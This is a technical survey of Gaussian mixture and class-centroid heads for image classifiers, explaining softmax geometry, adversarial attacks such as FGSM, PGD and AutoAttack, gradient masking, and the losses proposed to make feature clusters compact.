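# Gaussian mixture and class-centroid heads for image classifiers: feature geometry and adversarial robustness

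## Softmax heads, deep features and adversarial attacks

The head of an image classifier is its last stage, which chooses a class from the features a neural network has computed for an image. Most classifiers use a softmax head, which scores each class with a linear function of those features. Some researchers instead use Gaussian mixture or centroid heads, which give each class a location in feature space and score it by how close the image's features are to that location. Several of them claim that this makes classifiers harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong.

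A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, by far the larger, turns an image x into a feature vector z, a list of d numbers. The head turns z into one score per class. Each z is a point in d-dimensional space, so a set of images becomes a cloud of points. Compactness is how closely the points of one class gather around the class's central point, or centroid. Separation is how far apart the centroids of different classes are.

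### The softmax head

For each class i, a softmax head stores a weight vector W_i and a single number b_i, the bias. The score of the class, or logit, is

h_i = W_i·z + b_i

and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

Training uses gradient descent to adjust the encoder, weights and biases together to minimize the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Dividing the numerator and denominator of p_y by exp(h_y) lets us write the loss as log(1 + Σ exp(h_j − h_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes, so the loss depends only on differences between logits.

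The formula looks as if it has nothing to do with distance, but a line of school algebra shows otherwise. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper that also proposed a centroid head, completed the square. Expanding the squared distance from z to the point W_i/2 gives

‖z − W_i/2‖² = ‖z‖² − W_i·z + ‖W_i‖²/4

so that

W_i·z + b_i = −‖z − W_i/2‖² + (b_i + ‖W_i‖²/4) + ‖z‖²

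The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The head then scores each class by minus the squared distance to W_i/2, plus a fixed offset for the class.

For example, suppose two classes have W_1 = (2, 0), W_2 = (0, 2) and no biases, and the feature vector is z = (3, 1). The linear scores are 6 and 2, so class 1 leads by 4. The squared distances from z to the points W_i/2, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 5 and 9. Both offsets equal 1, so class 1 again leads by 4.

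The same conclusion comes out from the opposite end. Suppose the features of each class i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i, that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, and that class i makes up a fraction π_i of the images. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class i given z is, up to a constant,

−½(z − μ_i)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_i) + log π_i

Multiplying out gives the term −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is also the same for all classes and so drops out. The rest is linear in z, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_i and bias −½μ_iᵀΣ⁻¹μ_i + log π_i. If the covariance is the identity, the classes are equally frequent and all the means have the same length, the biases cancel too, and the score reduces to μ_i·z. Pang and colleagues used this reduction to show that their earlier Gaussian head was a softmax head with fixed weights. The quadratic term remains only when classes have different covariances, and the boundary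 between two classes is then a sphere or a more general curved surface instead of a flat one.

So a head with a shared covariance draws no boundary that a softmax head could not draw. The new heads differ mainly in what training constrains. In the two-class example, moving z from (3, 1) to (103, 101) changes the logits to 206 and 202. The lead is still 4, so the cross-entropy loss is unchanged, although the features now lie more than 140 units from (1, 0), the point that supposedly represents their class. Moving z to (30, 10) instead raises the lead to 40 and reduces the loss almost to zero. Cross-entropy therefore rewards moving outward but does not penalize drifting sideways. Pang and colleagues note that batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations, stops features from running off to infinity, but the loss still does not gather them around a point. The alternative heads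 add that pressure, for instance by fixing the centroids before training or by penalizing the squared distance from each feature vector to its own centroid.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and access

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance but that the classifier assigns to a wrong class. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong class.

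The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most experiments on these heads use CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1. That is about 3% of the range, and people hardly notice it. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, while a common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget.

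Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of any defense, while a black-box attacker lacks these and has two main options. The first is to send images to the classifier and study the returned scores. The second is to train a substitute network, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes.

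### How the attacks work

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes to an image matter, based on a linear score w·x. If an attacker shifts each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values. At ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the score moves by about 96m.

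Their attack, the **fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, treats the whole network as if it were linear near x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM with a large perturbation size of 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step it projects the image back into the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers usually run the procedure several times, each from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar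 loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but PGD worked far less well against later defenses.

The **C&W attack** turns the problem around. Rather than fix a budget and maximize the loss, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that succeeds. In the ℓ2 version they minimize

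‖δ‖² + c·max(max_{i≠t} h_i − h_t, 0)

where δ is the change to the image and t the target class. The second term is positive until the target's logit overtakes all the others. A binary search finds a small constant c that still yields a misclassification, since too large a value makes the search greedy and the change bigger than it need be. Experimenters report the result as an average distance, not an accuracy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had favored, came last.

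**SPSA** (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an old optimization method that needs no gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used it as an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attack draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, makes one copy of the image with a small multiple of the pattern added and another with the same multiple subtracted, and compares the classifier's output on the two copies. The difference estimates the slope along that pattern. The attack averages over many patterns to get a usable direction, then steps and projects as PGD does. Because it compares points a finite distance apart, SPSA can make progress where the exact gradient is zero or misleading.

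Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built **AutoAttack** so that the result would not depend on how hard or how skilfully the experimenter tuned the attack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size
- the same algorithm in targeted form, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits
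- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries per image

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components, two of which used the centroid head of Pang and colleagues. For all but one network, they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

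### Adversarial training

The defense that has held up best against such attacks changes the training data and can leave the head alone. Goodfellow and colleagues already mixed FGSM examples into training and cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

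Here θ denotes the network's parameters. Each training step runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates θ on the attacked images. This trains the encoder itself to keep its output stable. Their CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of about 47% at 8/255, which AutoAttack lowered only to 44%.

Adversarial training needs several extra passes through the network for every update, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Pang and colleagues' softmax runs, that accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.7%. A new head largely avoids both drawbacks, which explains much of its appeal.

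### Gradient masking

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or one exists and the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack causes, and high obscurity looks the same as robustness in a results table.

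Gradient masking is a common source of obscurity. A defense masks gradients if the gradients it offers an attacker are useless although adversarial examples remain within the budget. Some defenses do this by design, with non-differentiable steps or added randomness. It can also happen by accident, through nothing more than large logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇h_y + Σ p_i∇h_i

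with the sum again over the wrong classes. Multiply all logits by 1,000 and no decision changes, but p_y moves so close to 1 that the computer rounds every coefficient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network of this sort. It classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and still 79.7% under their cross-entropy attack, yet AutoAttack as a whole brought it down to 40.2%. Merely dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again. Heads that use squared distances as logits run into this range easily. If a feature vector sits on its own centroid and the next centroid is 15 units away, the correct class leads by 225, and exp(−225) is zero in the arithmetic that most networks use.

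Athalye and colleagues, who found masked gradients in seven of nine defenses from a single conference, list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- a one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none
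- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

Passing these checks does not by itself prove that a defense is robust. The most reliable test is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator tailors to the defense, for example by replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on distances to the centroids.

### The hypothesis behind the new heads

The argument for centroid heads is based on how classes are arranged in feature space. If softmax training spreads a class's features over a wide region, many of them may lie near a decision boundary, where a small shift changes the predicted class. If training instead packs each class into a tight cluster far from the others, an attacker has to move the features much further, and a small change to the image should not be enough to do that.

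Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had shown in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an ordinary one, and collecting more images is expensive. Pang and colleagues also suggest that crowding the existing images together in feature space gives each one enough close neighbors for robust learning. They present this as an intuition and then test it by experiment. They also had encouragement from an older result. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a stored point, were less vulnerable than the mostly linear networks in common use.

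Suppose a head picks the nearest centroid, two centroids are a distance D apart, and an image's features lie within r of their own centroid. The features must then move at least D/2 − r to reach the other class. But an attacker changes pixels, and the encoder determines how far the features move in response. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor K, its Lipschitz constant, the image must change by at least (D/2 − r)/K. Multiplying all features and centroids by ten widens the gap between clusters but also multiplies K by ten, so the minimum change to the image stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the underlying problem in 2014: if two images that look identical to a person land in different classes inside the network, then distance between features is a poor guide to how similar the images are.

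## How Gaussian mixture and centroid heads are built

Nearly all of these designs penalize the squared distance between an image's feature vector z and the centroid μ_y of its class y. A network can make this distance zero by mapping every image to the same point, but then it can't tell the classes apart. The designs differ mostly in how they prevent this. In the formulas below, M is the number of classes.

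### Center loss

The squared-distance penalty came from face recognition. Earlier methods there compared images in pairs or triples, pulling together two photographs of one person and pushing apart photographs of different people. The number of pairs and triples grows so fast with the size of the dataset that training becomes slow and unstable. In 2016 Yandong Wen and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a single distance per image, the center loss:

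L_center = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

With each batch of images, a rule separate from gradient descent moves each center in this design toward the average feature vector of its class, while gradient descent moves the features toward the centers.

Used alone, this procedure collapses because the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the features, without making the classes easier to separate. If it halves every feature vector, the centers halve too, and the loss falls to a quarter of its former value. The encoder can keep doing this until all features and centers are zero, as Pang and colleagues describe in their account of center loss.

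Wen and colleagues therefore trained with a sum, L_softmax + λL_center. The softmax term keeps the classes apart, because it cannot fall below log M (for M equally common classes) if all features sit at one point. The weight λ sets how strongly L_center pulls the features of each class together. At test time the ordinary softmax head classifies the image without using the centers. Pang and colleagues object that such training keeps trading separation between classes against compactness within them, and so cannot optimize for either alone.

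### Convolutional prototype learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, replaced the softmax head with one or more learned points, or prototypes, for each class. They assigned an image to the class of the nearest prototype. Learning vector quantization used the same rule long before deep networks, storing a few representative points per class to avoid comparing each new example with the whole training set, but it relied on hand-designed features. Yang and colleagues trained the prototypes and a convolutional encoder together by gradient descent.

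Their main loss turns distances into probabilities. With m_kj as the j-th prototype of class k,

p(y|x) = Σ_j exp(−γ‖z − m_yj‖²) / Σ_k Σ_j exp(−γ‖z − m_kj‖²)

and the loss is −log p(y|x). The constant γ sets how sharply probability falls with distance. Each exponential is, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian density with variance 1/(2γ) in every direction, so a class with several prototypes is itself a small Gaussian mixture.

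They also designed losses that look only at the nearest correct prototype and the nearest wrong one. One of these is

max(0, ‖z − m_right‖² − ‖z − m_wrong‖² + m)

which reaches zero once the wrong prototype is further away than the right one by a margin m, measured in squared distance. A sensible m depends on the scale of the features, which nobody knows in advance. A variant divides the difference by the sum of the two squared distances, which confines it between −1 and 1 and lets the designer pick m between 0 and 1. Both versions adjust only two prototypes per image. The cross-entropy version adjusts all of them and converges faster.

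None of these losses makes the features of a class compact. Yang and colleagues point out that the boundary between two prototypes is still flat, as with a softmax head, and that every point in feature space is still assigned to a known class. They therefore added the term λ‖z − m_y*‖², where m_y* is the closest prototype of the correct class. This term works like center loss, except that gradient descent updates the prototypes and a distance-based classifier replaces the softmax head. The cross-entropy term prevents collapse here too, because merged prototypes would give every class the same probability.

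Yang and colleagues mostly used "robustness" to mean the ability to reject images from unseen classes and to learn new classes with little extra work, rather than resistance to attacks. To add a class, they run its images through the existing encoder and use the average feature vector as the new prototype.

### The large-margin Gaussian mixture loss

Center loss combined with softmax measures similarity in two ways at once, by an inner product in the classifier and by Euclidean distance in the penalty. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, saw this as a flaw and derived both parts from one assumption, that the features of class k follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Λ_k. Let

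q_k = ½(z − μ_k)ᵀΛ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k)

be half the squared distance to centroid k, measured in units of that class's own spread. The classification term, for equally common classes, is

L_cls = −log [ A_y / (A_y + Σ A_k) ]

with the sum over the wrong classes, where

A_y = |Λ_y|^(−½) exp(−(1 + α)q_y) and A_k = |Λ_k|^(−½) exp(−q_k)

The likelihood term is

L_lkd = q_y + ½ log|Λ_y|

and the full loss is L_cls + λL_lkd. Gradient descent trains the encoder, the means and the covariances together. Wan and colleagues kept the covariance matrices diagonal, because updates to a full matrix can make it singular and so impossible to invert.

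With α = 0, the classification term is plain Bayes' rule. A positive α inflates the distance to the correct centroid during training, which makes the task harder. If all covariances are equal, the correct class scores highest only when q_k > (1 + α)q_y for every wrong class k. At α = 1, the squared distance to the nearest wrong centroid must be more than twice the squared distance to the correct one. The required margin, αq_y, grows with an image's distance from its own centroid, so it is largest for the images the network has learned worst. The margin must be proportional to a quantity that is never negative, such as squared distance. A softmax head's linear scores can be negative, and a margin proportional to a negative score would make the task easier.

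The margin depends on the correct label, so it is not used at test time, when the head picks the class with the highest probability under Bayes' rule. Wan and colleagues used smaller margins on datasets with more classes: α was 1.0 on MNIST, 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.01 on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

The first part of the likelihood term pulls in feature vectors that are closest to the correct centroid but still far from it. The second part, ½ log|Λ_y|, prevents the network from reducing q_y just by enlarging the class covariance Λ_y. With identity covariances, the term reduces to center loss plus a constant.

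The gradient with respect to z shows how the two terms share the work. The pull toward the correct centroid has the factor

(1 − p_y)(1 + α) + λ

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Early in training p_y is small and the classification term dominates. As p_y approaches 1 the first part vanishes, but λ remains and the features keep moving inward. Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 so that the likelihood term would take over only when training accuracy was close to its ceiling. The fitted Gaussians also give each new image a likelihood, which they used to flag suspicious inputs.

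A revised version has a different likelihood term. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, fixed every covariance to the identity and set out to maximize the likelihood of z under the whole mixture, instead of under the Gaussian of its own class. Doing this directly makes the features either shrink to the origin or grow without limit, depending on λ. They maximized a lower bound instead, which gives the penalty

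(1/M) Σ_k ‖z − μ_k‖²

over all classes, right and wrong. If μ̄ is the average of the centroids, some algebra turns this into

‖z − μ̄‖² + (1/M) Σ_k ‖μ_k − μ̄‖²

The revised penalty therefore pulls every feature vector toward the overall center and pulls the centroids toward one another. It limits how far the features spread but no longer pulls each class toward its own centroid. Only the classification term does that, and its pull weakens as the network becomes more confident. Although both losses are called Gaussian mixture loss, only the 2018 version directly rewards compact classes.

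### Placing the centroids before training

*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) fixes the class centroids, which prevents them from collapsing. It starts from a result that Bradley Efron published in 1975. Efron compared linear discriminant analysis, which fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance and then applies Bayes' rule, with logistic regression, the two-class form of a softmax head. He showed that when the data are Gaussian, discriminant analysis needs fewer examples to reach a given error rate, and that its advantage generally grows as the two Gaussians move apart.

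Images are nowhere near Gaussian as raw pixels, but an encoder might produce features that are. Pang and colleagues therefore chose the Gaussians first and trained the encoder to match them. Every class has identity covariance, and the means form a simplex arrangement, with

μ_i·μ_i = C and μ_i·μ_j = −C/(M − 1) for i ≠ j

This arrangement maximizes the smallest distance between any two centroids, given that the centroids average to zero and each has squared length at most C. Two centroids lie at opposite ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

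The algorithm fills in the coordinates of unit vectors one at a time:

1. Set μ_1 = (1, 0, …, 0) and all other vectors to zero.
2. For each i from 2 to M, go through j = 1, …, i − 1 and set the j-th coordinate of μ_i to −[1 + (M − 1)(μ_i·μ_j)] / [(M − 1)μ_j(j)], where μ_j(j) is the j-th coordinate of μ_j.
3. Once those coordinates are in place, set the i-th coordinate of μ_i to √(1 − ‖μ_i‖²), so that the vector has length 1.
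4. Multiply every vector by √C.

Each pass through step 2 solves μ_i·μ_j = −1/(M − 1) for the jth coordinate of μ_i, taking into account the coordinates already filled in. Later coordinates of μ_i don't change this product, because μ_j is zero from position j + 1 onward.

For three classes, μ_1 is (1, 0). The first coordinate of both μ_2 and μ_3 is −1/2. Step 3 makes the second coordinate of μ_2 √(3/4), or about 0.87. The first coordinates contribute 1/4 to the dot product of μ_2 and μ_3, so the formula gives −1.5/1.73, or about −0.87, for the second coordinate of μ_3. μ_3 then has length 1, so it needs no third coordinate. The last centroid never needs its own dimension, so the construction works whenever M is at most d + 1, where d is the number of features.

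Training minimizes cross-entropy on the probabilities from Bayes' rule:

L = −log [ π_y exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k π_k exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²) ]

Training updates only the encoder, while the designer sets C and the class frequencies π_k. The same formula gives the prediction at test time. Pang and colleagues chose C = 100 by cross-validation on CIFAR-10. If C is too small, the Gaussians overlap and errors are unavoidable. If C is too large, the encoder's weights have to grow sharply for its outputs to reach the centroids, and the network overfits.

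With ten classes, C = 100 puts neighboring centroids about 14.9 units apart. If an image's features lie exactly on the correct centroid, the log-probability of the correct class is 111 higher than that of any other class. Making one class five times as common as another shifts the difference between their log-probabilities by only 1.6. This is why Pang and colleagues found that setting π_k correctly on unbalanced data hardly changed the output.

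When classes are equally frequent, this is still a softmax head with fixed weights, so features can move far from their centroids without raising the loss.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

In their 2019 paper, Pang and colleagues kept the fixed centroids and dropped the softmax from training. The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss is

L_MMC = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

The formula is the same as center loss, except that μ_y is fixed. An encoder that maps every image to the origin now has a loss of ½ × 100 = 50 per image, because the centroids have length 10 (the same scale as C = 100). The separation between centroids is set before training, so the network only has to learn compactness.

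The loss has no terms for the wrong classes, so training becomes a regression problem in which each image has a target point, the centroid μ_y of its class. The gradient with respect to the features z is z − μ_y, which shrinks only as the features approach the target, whereas a softmax gradient fades once the correct class scores well above the others. At test time the head predicts the class with the nearest centroid, and it can apply a softmax to the negative distances to give probabilities.

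Pang and colleagues considered the plain distance ‖z − μ_y‖ and the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Statisticians often prefer these losses because outliers influence them less. That is a drawback in adversarial training, because attacked images behave like outliers and the network should learn from them. The squared distance gives these images more weight.

Rigid targets may ask too much of an encoder on a hard dataset. Wan and colleagues criticized the 2018 design on similar grounds, saying that its results depend on a carefully chosen centroid length and are good only on simple datasets such as MNIST. Pang and colleagues proposed two looser variants in 2019 but left their testing to future work. The elastic version lets each centroid move and charges it for leaving its assigned place μ*_y:

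½‖z − μ_y‖² + (1/2α)‖μ_y − μ*_y‖²

Here α controls how freely the centroids can move and is unrelated to the margin in the Gaussian mixture loss. As α goes to zero, the centroids become fixed and the method reduces to MMC.

The hierarchical version places related classes closer together than unrelated ones, whereas a simplex arrangement places all classes equally far apart. For CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 families of five, the hierarchical version first places 20 family centers with the algorithm above, then arranges five class centroids around each center at a much smaller scale.

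### Matching batch statistics to a target

MMC's loss is lowest when every image of a class maps to the same point. *Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the features of each class to follow a Gaussian of a chosen width. Its Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss uses an encoder with M outputs, one per class. The target Gaussian for class i has its mean at distance μ_T along the i-th axis and a covariance of σ_T² times the identity. These means also form a simplex, with every pair √2·μ_T apart.

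The loss compares these targets with statistics of the current batch. For each class, let m_i be the average and S_i the covariance of its feature vectors in the batch. With σ_T = 1, the value that Ali and colleagues used, the loss for class i is

L_i = tr(S_i) − log|S_i| − M + ‖m_i − μ_i‖²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the batch's Gaussian and the target. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, each contributes r − 1 − log r, where r is its variance. That is zero at r = 1, rises slowly for larger r, and goes to infinity as r approaches zero. A class that shrinks to a point therefore pays an unlimited penalty.

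The log|S_i| term also needs large batches. A covariance matrix computed from n feature vectors has rank at most n − 1, so in M dimensions its determinant is zero unless the batch holds more than M images of the class. As written, the formula requires at least 110 images per batch for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred.

The mean and covariance also give little information about the few images furthest from the mean. To control these tails, Ali and colleagues added the term 0.2 × (K_i − 3) for each class, where K_i is the average kurtosis of the coordinates. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. They did not square the difference or take its absolute value, so the term still rewards lighter tails when K_i is below 3.

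They set μ_T to 70 after trying values from 0.5 to 300 on MNIST. Values of about 20 and above gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy. At test time the head picks the class with the largest of its M outputs, which is also the class with the nearest target mean because the means have equal length. A network can train with this loss from scratch or switch to it after ordinary cross-entropy training.

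### Constraining intermediate layers

All the losses so far act on the features that enter the head. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that classes should be well separated at several depths of the network. They pictured all the feature vectors an attacker can reach from one image within the budget as a region in feature space. The attacker's job is easier when regions from different classes overlap, and they wanted to prevent such overlap before the last layer as well. Their prototype conformity loss, for one image, is

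L_PC = ‖z − μ_y‖ − 1/(M − 1) · Σ_{k≠y} ( ‖z − μ_k‖ + ‖μ_y − μ_k‖ )

The first part pulls the features toward their own trainable centroid. The sum pushes the features away from the other centroids and the centroids away from each other. The distances are not squared.

This loss has the opposite problem to center loss. Doubling all features and centroids doubles its value, which is negative for a well-separated class, so scaling them up always lowers the loss for that class. If z sits exactly on μ_y, the loss is minus twice the average distance to the other centroids, with no lower limit. Nothing in the formula fixes the scale, so any limit on it has to come from the rest of the network.

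Mustafa and colleagues added L_PC to the softmax cross-entropy. They also applied it to intermediate layers through small auxiliary branches, each of which reduces a layer's output to a shorter vector and has its own set of centroids. For CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer ResNet, which they count as six blocks, and applied L_PC to the outputs of the third, fourth and fifth. Applying it to only the first block cut accuracy on clean images from 90.8% to 74.3%, because layers that early cannot yet separate the classes. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on cross-entropy alone, then for 300 on the combined loss.

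Their paper defines a nearest-centroid rule for test time, but the networks in their experiments classified with an ordinary softmax head. They found that the two rules performed equally well.

### One feature vector under three losses

For three classes in two dimensions, the algorithm above gives centroids of length 2 at μ_1 = (2, 0), μ_2 = (−1, 1.73) and μ_3 = (−1, −1.73). If an image of class 1 has the feature vector z = (3, 1), its squared distances to the centroids are 2, 16.54 and 23.46, so every rule classifies it correctly.

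For the softmax head, use the centroids as weight vectors and no biases. The scores z·μ_k are 6, −1.27 and −4.73, and the loss is

log(1 + e^(−7.27) + e^(−10.73)) ≈ 0.0007

The Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis loss has the same value, since the centroids have equal length.

With identity covariances, α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the half squared distances q in the 2018 Gaussian mixture loss are 1, 8.27 and 11.73. The margin raises the first to 1.3, which reduces its gaps to the other two to 6.97 and 10.43 and gives a classification term of 0.0010. The likelihood term adds 0.1 × 1, for a total of 0.101. The MMC loss is ½ × 2 = 1.

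The gradients differ just as much. The gradient with respect to z has length 0.0025 under softmax, 0.14 under the Gaussian mixture loss and 1.41 under MMC. The softmax gradient also drives z further out, while the other two draw it back toward (2, 0). Moving z shows the effect on the losses:

| Position of z | Softmax | Gaussian mixture (2018) | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), on the centroid | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0 |
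| (3, 1) | 0.0007 | 0.101 | 1 |
| (6, 2) | 0.0000005 | 1.00 | 10 |

Of the three positions, the centroid has the highest loss under softmax and the lowest under the other two losses, although the classification term of the Gaussian mixture loss still pushes features slightly outward there.

### The designs side by side

In the covariance column, "none" means that the design has no explicit Gaussian model.

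| Design | Centroids | Covariance | Softmax in training? | Layers constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss (2016) | Learned, by a separate update rule | None | Yes, on linear scores | Final features |
| Convolutional prototype learning (2018) | Learned, one or more per class | Same in all directions, set by γ | Yes, on distances (main version) | Final features |
| Large-margin Gaussian mixture (2018) | Learned | Diagonal, learned for each class | Yes, on distances | Final features |
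| Revised Gaussian mixture (2020) | Learned | Identity | Yes, on distances | Final features |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis (2018) | Fixed simplex | Identity | Yes, on distances | Final features |
| MMC (2019) | Fixed simplex | Identity | No | Final features |
| Gaussian class-conditional simplex (2020) | Fixed simplex | Fixed target, σ_T² times the identity | No | Final outputs, one per class |
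| Prototype conformity (2019) | Learned | None | Yes, on linear scores | Final features and intermediate layers |

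## Mathematical analysis of the feature geometry

Pang and colleagues introduced the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss with a mathematical argument for leaving the softmax out of training. They compared losses by how densely each packs training images into feature space. They define the density near a feature vector as the number of training images per unit volume in the small region where the loss for class y lies between t and t + Δt. This definition treats the density as constant along each contour of the loss, on the grounds that gradient descent moves features across the contours and not along them.

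If class y has N_y training images and p_y(t) is the probability density of their losses, the region contains about N_y·p_y(t)·Δt of these images. Its volume depends on the loss.

### Density around an MMC centroid

The MMC loss ½‖z − μ_y‖² equals t on a sphere of radius √(2t) around the centroid. The ball inside that sphere has volume v(2t)^(d/2), where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Differentiating with respect to t gives the volume of the thin shell between t and t + Δt:

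d·v·(2t)^((d−2)/2)·Δt

The density is therefore proportional to

N_y·p_y(t) / t^((d−2)/2)

Pang and colleagues print the exponent as (d−1)/2. Their appendix multiplies the surface area of the sphere by Δt, as if Δt were the thickness of the shell. But the loss grows with the square of the radius, so the thickness is Δt/√(2t). With Δt = 0.01, the shell is 0.01 thick at radius 1 and 0.001 at radius 10.

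The correction is easy to check in two dimensions. The disc where the loss is below 1 has area 2π, and so does the ring where the loss is between 1 and 2. Equal steps in loss add equal areas, so the exponent of t should be zero at d = 2, as (d−2)/2 is.

A Gaussian gives a second check. If the features of a class are Gaussian around the centroid with variance s² in every direction, then p_y(t) is proportional to t^((d−2)/2)·exp(−t/s²). Dividing by the shell volume cancels the power of t and recovers the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−‖z − μ_y‖²/2s²). The printed exponent would leave an extra factor of 1/√t, making the density infinite at the centroid.

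The slip hardly changes the size of the effect. With 64 features, halving the loss shrinks the shell by a factor of 2^31 instead of 2^31.5. A bigger limitation is that the theorem converts a distribution of losses into a density of features but does not determine which distribution training will produce. Pang and colleagues conclude that the density rises exponentially as the loss falls to zero, but in the Gaussian check the density at the centroid is finite, because few images have losses that low.

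The MMC loss supports the claim of compactness more simply, because an image with loss t lies exactly √(2t) from its centroid. If the average loss over the training images is 0.5, at most 1.8% of them can lie more than 7.45 units away, since each of those has a loss of more than 27.7.

### Density under softmax-type losses

The companion theorem covers losses that pass logits through a softmax. Pang and colleagues write the logit of class i as

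h_i = −s_i‖z − μ_i‖² + B_i

where s_i is larger for a class with a tighter Gaussian and B_i is a constant. They keep only the strongest wrong class, k, in the softmax. This changes the gap between the correct logit and its competition by at most log(M − 1), about 2.2 for ten classes. The loss then equals t where

h_y − h_k = −log(eᵗ − 1)

If s_y and s_k differ, the solution is a sphere with center

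a = (s_y·μ_y − s_k·μ_k)/(s_y − s_k)

and squared radius

R² = s_y·s_k‖μ_y − μ_k‖²/(s_y − s_k)² + (B_y − B_k)/(s_y − s_k) + log(eᵗ − 1)/(s_y − s_k)

As t approaches zero, log(eᵗ − 1) goes to minus infinity. If the correct class is the wider one, s_y − s_k is negative, so the radius grows without limit and the loss approaches its minimum only infinitely far out. If the correct class is the tighter one, the radius shrinks to zero at a positive loss, which is the minimum.

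For example, suppose a tight class has its centroid at (0, 0) with s = 2, a wide class has its centroid at (4, 0) with s = 1, and both constants B are zero. The spheres are then centered at (−4, 0). When the features of a wide-class image are at the wide centroid, the wide class's logit is 32 higher than the tight class's. At (6, 0) the difference is 68, so moving past the centroid lowers the loss. At (−12, 0), which is 16 units from the wide centroid and on the far side of the tight class, the difference is 32 and the loss is the same as at the wide centroid.

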